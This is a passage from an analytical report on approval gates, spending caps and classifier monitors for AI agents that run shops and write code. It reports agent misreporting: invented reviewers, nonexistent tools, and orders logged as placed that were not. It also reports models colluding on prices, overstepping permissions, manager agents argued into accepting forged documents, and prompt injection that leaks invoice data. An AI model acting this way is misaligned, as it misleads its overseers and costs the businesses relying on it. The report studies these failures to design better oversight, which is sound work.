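Even then, most of the first phase's concessions were too small for a per-action cap to catch. Suppose the shop buys a snack for $8 and prices it at $10. The 25% discount lowers the price to $7.50, so the shop loses 50 cents on every sale to an employee, and nearly all its customers are employees. Each discount is only $2.50, so a cumulative cap of $50 a week on discounts would allow twenty of them. A rule against selling below cost would block the first one.

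The store credit could have escaped the cap in the same way, since the agent's original offer was a single $50 credit.

Promises are harder to limit because the agent makes them in chat. The onion contract and the job offer involved no payment tool, so a cap on payments would not have applied to them. Both would have gone to review under the lamp shop's rule for promises in the agent's own words.

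People stopped two bad actions by agents running Andon Labs' machines. Somebody impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each, but the company bought none because a person still had to complete every purchase. A reviewer also stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million. Neither decision required expert judgment, and anyone who saw the MacBook order could tell that the $5 price was wrong.

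An approval step also needs someone to respond to requests. Andon Labs staff handled refunds by hand. Once, when they did not respond for a while, the manager agent filled its notes with warnings of a "nuclear payment" crisis and created many useless tasks. A shop should tell the agent when to expect an answer, and have the software hold the request until then without calling the model again.

A company also cannot find out which controls exist by asking the agent. An agent running on the small model gpt-oss-20b told an Andon Labs founder that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every price change. When asked for their names, it invented four people. Another agent, running on GPT-5, correctly said that a person made the final click on Amazon purchases, but it also described in detail a nonexistent tool that filled the cart.

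### Procedures and better records

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The agent received a CRM system, a web browser and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering a special item. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble with customers.

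The business expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says written procedures were among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its prompt was then changed to require checking both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

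A checklist can catch errors that a cap misses. A $40 quote for a cube that costs $60 is below an $80 cap, but an agent that looks up the cost first may notice the loss. But the checklist was only an instruction, and the agent could skip it. A company can enforce the same step in code by making the price tool reject any new product without a recorded cost, much as the bank's agent could not start a transfer before verifying the caller. Payment links depend even less on the model. If the tool won't order a special item until the customer has paid, the shop can't be left with a cube that a customer requested but never paid for.

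It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, prompts and management over the same months and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Customer behavior also changed, as employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

The customers were unusual. Andon Labs reports several attempts to trick its agents on most days at every site, far more than an ordinary shop would expect. But the same people also warned the agents about the law against onion futures and put up with cancelled orders, which a thief would not do. The sums lost are therefore a poor guide to what another business would lose. The types of failure are a better guide to what could happen elsewhere, because a single sale of $50,000 in credit shows that an agent with that freedom may make one.

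### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. After Cash started, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but Anthropic reports that it granted about eight times as many, which means it refused about one in nine.

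Anthropic does not report how many of the 900 requests Cash should have refused, so Cash's catch rate, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, cannot be calculated from its refusal rate. If only 100 requests were unreasonable and Cash refused exactly those, it caught everything, but if 450 were unreasonable, it caught at most 22%.

Cash still seems to have been too lenient. While discounts fell, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a refund usually costs more than a discount. Take a hypothetical shop that gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $20 a month, for a total of $400. With 80% fewer discounts and three times the refunds, it would give away $640. A manager can therefore meet a target for discounts while the shop gives away more, so a cap on concessions should cover discounts, refunds, credits and free goods together. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have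 become profitable in spite of Cash.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic attributes many of their shared weaknesses to this. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius grants a discount because a customer gives a sympathetic reason, then passes that reason to its manager, Cash, which has the same training.

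The benefit of having a second model review Claudius's decisions depends on whether its mistakes are independent of Claudius's. If Claudius proposes a bad concession in 10% of cases and an independent reviewer misses 10% of those, bad concessions get through in 1% of cases. If the reviewer misses every one because it accepts the same arguments Claudius did, the rate stays at 10% despite the added cost of the second model.

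The two agents' judgments can become even more alike when they talk to each other. In one exchange from Andon Labs, an operations agent proposed selling gym passes for "$500+ monthly recurring with zero risk". The manager agent replied enthusiastically and repeated the phrase without checking the risk. Anthropic sometimes found that Claudius and Cash had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

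Cash was also unreliable with figures. One of its messages gives a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should be $12,350.80. The $63.55 error does little harm in a motivational message, but an approver that decides whether a budget can cover another refund should get the total from code.

Neither organization describes trying a manager that runs on a different model. That might help with some errors, but Andon Labs used six models and found all its agents very sycophantic (too eager to please). It may help more to change what the approver sees. The approver could receive the item's cost, the customer's past refunds and the written policy, but not the customer's plea or the agent's summary of it. Another option is a classifier trained only to judge proposed actions. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which designed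 and ordered custom merchandise, and attributes this partly to the clear division of work. Clothius took over a separate job and did not have to judge Claudius's decisions.

### The newsroom test

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists test both versions. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the first version again ran on Sonnet 3.7, started with $1,000 and needed a person's approval for each purchase. It refused unsuitable requests while a handful of colleagues used it. Then nearly 70 joined the chat, and some used long arguments and a made-up company rule to persuade it to set all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, so the starting balance had apparently not worked as a firm spending limit. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, and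 its headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars.

The purchase gate did not prevent this. The journalist who ran the test had to approve each order, so she presumably approved the PlayStation. She wanted to see what the agent would do and had little reason to protect its budget. The gate also covered only purchases, but the agent lost money through the prices it set. A minimum price in the checkout software would have blocked the giveaway regardless of what anyone wrote in the chat.

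The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, had a manager agent named Cash and could place orders of up to $80 on its own. For a while the two agents turned down price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter posted forged documents in which a board of directors suspended Cash's authority. Claudius correctly warned that they looked fabricated, and Cash demanded confirmation from named people. But after further discussion with Claudius, Cash accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

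A second agent can therefore detect a bad request, at least at first, but the shop lost that benefit because the decision stayed open to argument. An approval system can record a refusal as final and let only a person reopen it, through a screen that customers and agents cannot write to. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs suspect a full context window caused the failure, which is also how Yue explains the loss of her instruction. A refusal stored in software would remain in force even when the context window is full.

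### Stores and a café in 2026

In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson claims that the office machine now does about as well as people could and that it had become "a bit boring" after six months. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a newsroom test at Fortune partly supports him. About 25 journalists tried to mislead an agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. But with dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. A company can catch this kind of error by comparing the agent's notes with the supplier's receipts.

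In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to make a profit while spending less than $100,000. People signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs formally employs the two staff members. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the lease costs $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in total, so a person made the largest known commitment.

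Luna seems to handle its budget better than the vending agents did. Petersson says in PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* that the earlier agents kept buying because they did not understand how close they were to bankruptcy, and that Luna has a firmer grasp of its funds. But *When an AI agent opens a new store*, drawing on news reports from the spring, put the shop's revenue at only $2,000. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A budget limits how much an unsuccessful shop can lose but does not attract customers.

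Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of its agent, Luna, claims that Luna makes most decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it meets constraints such as broken tools. Luna has also claimed to have signed the lease. Asking the Board depends on the agent noticing that it has a problem.

Mona, the agent running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, made small, pointless purchases. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A spending cap would probably allow both orders. The baristas could have quickly spotted and stopped them, so the café could have staff approve the first order of any new ingredient, whatever it costs.

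Written procedures have also proved unreliable when the agent has to remember them. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a policy on the matter but needed a reminder of it before the dismissal. Software could have compared the shift records with the policy after every late arrival and sent the case to a person, since nobody should lose a job without human review.

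Andon Labs also tests newer models in a simulation, Vending-Bench. In its second version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending business for a simulated year and must deal with problems such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competition between three models with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models had also begun to coordinate their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Real shops that agree on prices risk breaking competition law, and a spending cap or a minimum price set by the company would not block such an agreement. The company would have to keep the agent from emailing competitors, for example by limiting its mail tool to customers and approved suppliers.

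## Approval prompts in Claude Code and the classifier that replaced them

Andon Labs' staff approved purchases for a handful of vending machines. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to answer far more requests, because the agent edits files and runs shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a post from March 2026, the agent by default asked for approval before every file write and every command. The developer saw the text of the command and allowed or refused it. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most users to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the commands.

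### How people answered the prompts

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic concludes that many users approve single commands by reflex.

The 97% alone doesn't establish that. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a careful reader will approve 99.9% of prompts. Developers may also reject a plan because they prefer another solution, while a single command rarely gives them a reason to object. Plans are also easier to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that technical users can judge the raw text of a command, but other people typically can't.

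Users' settings are better evidence. Claude Code lets users write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so allowing any Python program removes the approval prompt's protection almost as completely as allowing every command. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had in effect removed that protection; in the second, about 24% had. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

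Outside researchers found similar behaviour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that inadequate or missing user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, including some of the same incidents, the prompt didn't show enough information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script it runs may contain anything. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

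This is usually called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity consider it a core vulnerability. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one, while a reviewer who gets three hundred approves the malicious one along with the rest.

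### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which Claude Code checks an action in auto mode:

1. If the action matches an allow, ask or deny rule, that rule usually settles it.
2. Otherwise, reading a file or editing one in the project folder needs no review, with a few exceptions.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

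Auto mode ignores allow-rules that are broad enough to run any program, so the commands they used to wave through now reach the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not read what the agent wrote about those calls or what the tools returned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision. Cash, the manager in the newsroom test, accepted forged documents after a similar discussion with Claudius. Excluding tool results also matters because prompt injection usually enters through them.

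This protection also limits what the classifier can check. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest-looking name on a shared system. The classifier's input shows which job the agent is trying to delete, but not whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The classifier blocks the call because the user may have meant another job.

The actions the classifier blocks by default include mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, new access permissions and the sending of sensitive data to outsiders. In an incident at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

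A user can clear most blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, the agent can overwrite a project's shared history if the user names that operation and the branch, but not if the user only says "Clean up the repo." Nothing the user writes can clear a hard deny. The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets out of the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denies.

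Even a hard deny is a sentence that the classifier has to interpret, so it can fail where code would not. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary software applies before the call reaches the classifier. Anthropic also recommends deny rules for limits that a user states in the chat, because the classifier enforces an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying" only while the message is still in the conversation. Compaction can remove the message, and Yue believes this happened to her instruction.

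When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In a scheduled run there may be nobody to prompt, in which case the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. A shop whose agent answers complaints overnight would want the run to end when an email is blocked, and the email to wait for an employee.

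Auto mode became the default on August 14 for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and later for interactive sessions on every plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### One dangerous command per tester

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command.

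The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

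Of the 116 commands the classifier let through, the testers caught 6, about 5%. Using both the classifier and approval prompts would have raised a company's catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers had been answering prompts all along, and a person who sees only a few doubtful actions might read them more closely. The study did not test this.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes such a decline but does not establish it. Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, since the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may have had trouble reading the commands, or seen no reason to try.

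The testers had little at stake, because the code wasn't theirs and they lost nothing if a database in the test environment was deleted. A developer whose own project is at risk would presumably look harder, although knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual. The swapped commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch, because it compares commands with what the user asked for, and a command inserted from outside presumably has nothing to do with the task.

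The study measured only how many harmful actions were caught, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also needs to count how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, which the August post doesn't report. Anthropic also designed the study, sells the product and benefits when its agents run longer without stopping. The gap between 143 and 937 is still too wide for these objections to reverse the result. The study is good evidence that the classifier beats a person who isn't paying attention, but little evidence of how it compares with an attentive reviewer.

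### Real sessions and earlier error rates

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

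These users had something to lose, which answers the main objection to the tester study. But they chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share of its flagged sessions falls without any gain in safety. Anthropic doesn't give the rate of harmful sessions among all sessions, which would help settle this.

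The first version of the classifier, from March 2026, ran on an older model, and Anthropic published both kinds of error for it. A fast first check flagged suspicious actions, and a slower second check then reasoned about those:

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
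| Artificial data leaks missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed nearly all the false alarms but let more bad actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. Yan notes that automated permission systems also missed some escalations in an independent benchmark that used deliberately ambiguous prompts.

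Anthropic called the 17% a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, and "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Cursor's classifier

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar feature. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. At some of Cursor's business customers, about 40% of actions had previously been blocked.

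These figures measure how little the classifier disrupts work. They can't be compared with Anthropic's 89%, because a classifier that blocks 4% of actions could be catching every dangerous one or hardly any. Cursor tested whether its classifier blocked safe actions or allowed dangerous ones, using 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and artificial cases of agents reading secrets or touching live data, but Gomes and McPeak do not give the results. They also ran the same case repeatedly and tightened the policy if the decisions were inconsistent, such as six allowed and four blocked. A shop could check its own classifier this way by running each of a dozen old refunds several times.

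Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides, while Anthropic's cannot. Cursor's can therefore check the contents of `setup.py` rather than rely on the file's name. This gives it information that Anthropic's classifier lacks, but it also means that text in the file can influence its decision.

### More autonomy and more interruptions

Many users had stopped approving every action before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

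Anthropic takes this to mean that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action.

The numbers fit that reading but don't prove it. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the shift may reflect users finding the setting that turns prompts off. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from habit or a need to keep moving.

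Supervising agents by interrupting them also suits software better than most work. Anthropic points out that developers can test and review code before release, and that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the output can take significant effort. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents, almost half were for software. Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample looked irreversible, and Anthropic gave emailing a customer as an example.

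### Refunds and emails

The October change extends auto mode beyond programming. Since July, Claude has been able to draft, send and organize email through Microsoft 365 if an administrator enables it (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). Anthropic's browser agent can run with manual approval, automatic review or no checks (*Claude for Chrome permissions guide*). But the August safety figures all come from Claude Code, so they are not direct evidence about email or payments.

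Approval fatigue probably carries over to shop employees, because it doesn't depend on code. An employee who approves 200 refunds a day has the same reasons to click through as a developer. But refund requests are easier to judge. Anyone can see that a $600 refund on a $60 lamp is wrong if the screen shows both numbers. The employee may also remember that the customer has reported three cracked lamps since spring. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A fourth refund looks like a first one unless the screen shows the history. An employee who can see that history may well catch more than 13.6% of bad refunds.

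The employee should also be able to correct a request. The Singapore Consensus describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control back to a person, who can change the arguments before the action runs. An employee could then change a $600 refund to $60 instead of refusing it and leaving the agent to try again. If the employee does refuse a refund, the agent should stop trying. Trying another approach is useful when the agent is writing code, but an agent whose $380 refund was refused might offer store credit or issue two refunds of $190.

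A classifier of Anthropic's design would be poorly suited to judging refunds. Its input would include the call for a $600 refund but not the $60 price from the order lookup, because that price is a tool result. The customer's complaint would also be missing if the shop's program passed the email on as a tool result. If the program passed it on as the user's message, a customer who wrote "refund me $600" would look like a user explicitly asking for the refund, and in Claude Code an explicit request from the user overrides most blocks.

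If the shop's program has the price, a line of code can compare it with the refund. This is more reliable than giving the classifier the price as a trusted fact, which Claude Code has a field for, because the classifier missed one case in nine in the tester study. A classifier is more useful for checking the text of emails. Claude Code's default rules block messages that contain sensitive details unless the user has authorized those details for that recipient. A shop would have to add its own rule about promises of compensation and test it on old emails. For messages that need a person's approval, a company can set a connected tool to "ask" in Claude Code, which sends the request to the user without passing it through the classifier.

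The tester study is also relevant to how many refunds a shop should send for review. Suppose 200 refunds a day include eight wrong ones, spread evenly, and an employee catches 17% of the wrong ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Reviewing all 200 would stop an average of 0.64 wrong refunds a day, while reviewing 50 picked at random would stop only 0.34. If the shop picks the 50 most suspicious refunds and these include six of the eight wrong ones, the employee would stop an average of 1.02 a day and still miss about seven. Sending fewer requests therefore helps only if the shop is good at choosing which refunds to review.

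## Two experiments on what people approve

Anthropic's testers had to judge shell commands, which many shop employees could not read. Two other experiments from 2026 used requests that need no technical knowledge, such as buying travel insurance or sending a file to an auditor. One compared ways of deciding when to ask a person, and the other compared what the approval screen shows.

### A simulated day with an assistant

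In August 2026, Yan tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and trip planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which eleven were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Yan preregistered the study by filing the planned analysis before collecting the data.

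The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), participants chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first or must never act. Five actions that fitted no category ran automatically.

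| | Approval of every action | Model review | Participant's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245 actions) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The participants' own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions ran in every group, so approval of every action and model review did not block more overreach simply by refusing everything.

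The rules reduced the number of prompts, but it is uncertain whether they saved time. The adjusted estimate was a saving of 12.9 seconds compared with approving everything, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. People write the rules only once, so any saving might grow over a longer period.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, they had to decide on 199 of the 245 overreach actions themselves, and they approved 133 of those (67%). Another 15 overreach actions ran under "allow" rules.

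Approval was more common in this group for every one of the seven actions, including these three:

| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | Approval of every action | Model review | Participant's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
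| All seven actions | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The last column leaves out people whose rules already allowed or blocked the action. Anyone firmly opposed to an action could have chosen "never", so those who still received a prompt may have been more permissive from the start. That explains only part of the gap. Of all 35 people in the group, 19 let the assistant read their private messages (17 by approving and two through an "allow" rule), compared with 12 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action.

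The broad categories explain some of the "ask" rules. A ban on spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride. For private information, 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask", even though "never" would not have blocked any required action. They could not know that when they wrote the rule, and keeping the decision open may have seemed the careful choice.

People's earlier answers also did not predict their decisions well. In 56 cases, the assistant asked for approval under a participant's "ask" rule after that participant had answered "never" to an example of the same action. Participants approved 24 of these requests. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as the one in *Let the Agent Do It?*, where 58.9% of software practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

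The study does not explain why people with rules approved more, and nobody asked them. They may have assumed that a request was acceptable because it had passed their own rule.

The overreach label covers every action outside the assigned task, including a phone call to the airport that nearly everyone welcomed. Participants were spending imaginary money on their own imaginary trip, so they could reasonably decide they wanted travel insurance they hadn't asked for, whereas an employee who approves an unrequested $50 credit is spending the shop's money. The blocking rates therefore don't measure how often people catch harmful actions, and people might be stricter if the money were real.

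Recruitment is a smaller problem. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the group with rules. Among the 94 eligible people from the initial recruitment, the group with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, so the later recruits did not create the difference. But only 16 of those 94 people were in the group with rules.

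The result for model review depends on the model having referred every case of overreach to a person. If it had missed some, those actions would have run without an approval prompt.

### Standing rules that settle a decision

An "ask" rule leaves the decision for an employee to make later, so a company should account for the time that takes. Under a rule such as "ask before sending email", the same employee has to review an email that gives a delivery date and one that promises $600. Narrower rules can settle many of these cases in advance. The shop can allow delivery dates from a template, forbid changes to bank details, and keep "ask" for promises. Yan suggests that before people choose an "ask" rule, they see examples of what they would have to review and an estimate of how often. A shop can get that estimate from last week's log.

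Yan also suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient. The shop should first check that those approvals were correct.

Someone also has to decide which tools fall under each rule. Yan built software that uses a model to sort tools into categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each category, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered. The experiment avoided this problem by using categories Yan had assigned by hand. A shop with a dozen tools can also assign its categories by hand.

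Commercial products offer similar choices, but the settings may not work as their names suggest. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It once created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected, and said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. Users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, could not withdraw access to a folder during a session. These products change quickly, so a company should test each setting with a harmless action and check that it can revoke any permission it grants.

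### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval screen leaves out the reason it is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, from November 2026, gives an example. An agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and the user allows it to share "summary totals only" with an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing injected instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

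The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who sees only those facts has no reason to refuse. But the file breaks the user's limit because the agent had earlier filled it with rows instead of totals.

To detect this, the paper's software records every tool call and tracks the sources of each file. A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent used to write it. The software can then trace `report.csv` to the raw rows and compare the proposed email with the user's limit. A proper summary also comes from the raw rows, so the software uses the recorded operations, and never the agent's own account, to determine whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

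### Four approval screens

The experiment tested how much of this information reviewers need. The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original limits and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect above the buttons. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the limit.

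| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 s |
| With original limits and history | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 s |
| With a stated consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 s |

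Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last step only rearranged those facts, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Each screen had only 20 participants, so a few unusually careful people could account for much of that difference. The researchers did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

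Better screens also take longer to review and lead people to refuse more good requests. Suppose an employee gets 50 requests a day, two of them bad, and behaves like the volunteers. With the short description, the employee stops an average of 0.9 bad requests and wrongly refuses 4 of the 48 good ones, in about 14 minutes. With the fullest screen, the employee stops 1.5 and wrongly refuses 6.8, in about 28 minutes. The fullest screen is worthwhile if a bad request costs hundreds of dollars and a wrong refusal only means a second look, but it isn't worthwhile for $10 refunds.

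A real employee would probably be less alert than the volunteers, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. An employee who sees two bad requests in 50 may stop looking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation also erodes the skills that reviewers need. It recommends rotating reviewers and preserving their knowledge of the work. In the shop, each reviewer could handle a few complaints a week entirely without the agent, to stay familiar with ordinary refunds.

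### Harm spread over several steps

The stated consequence did not help with the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the stated consequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram might work better.

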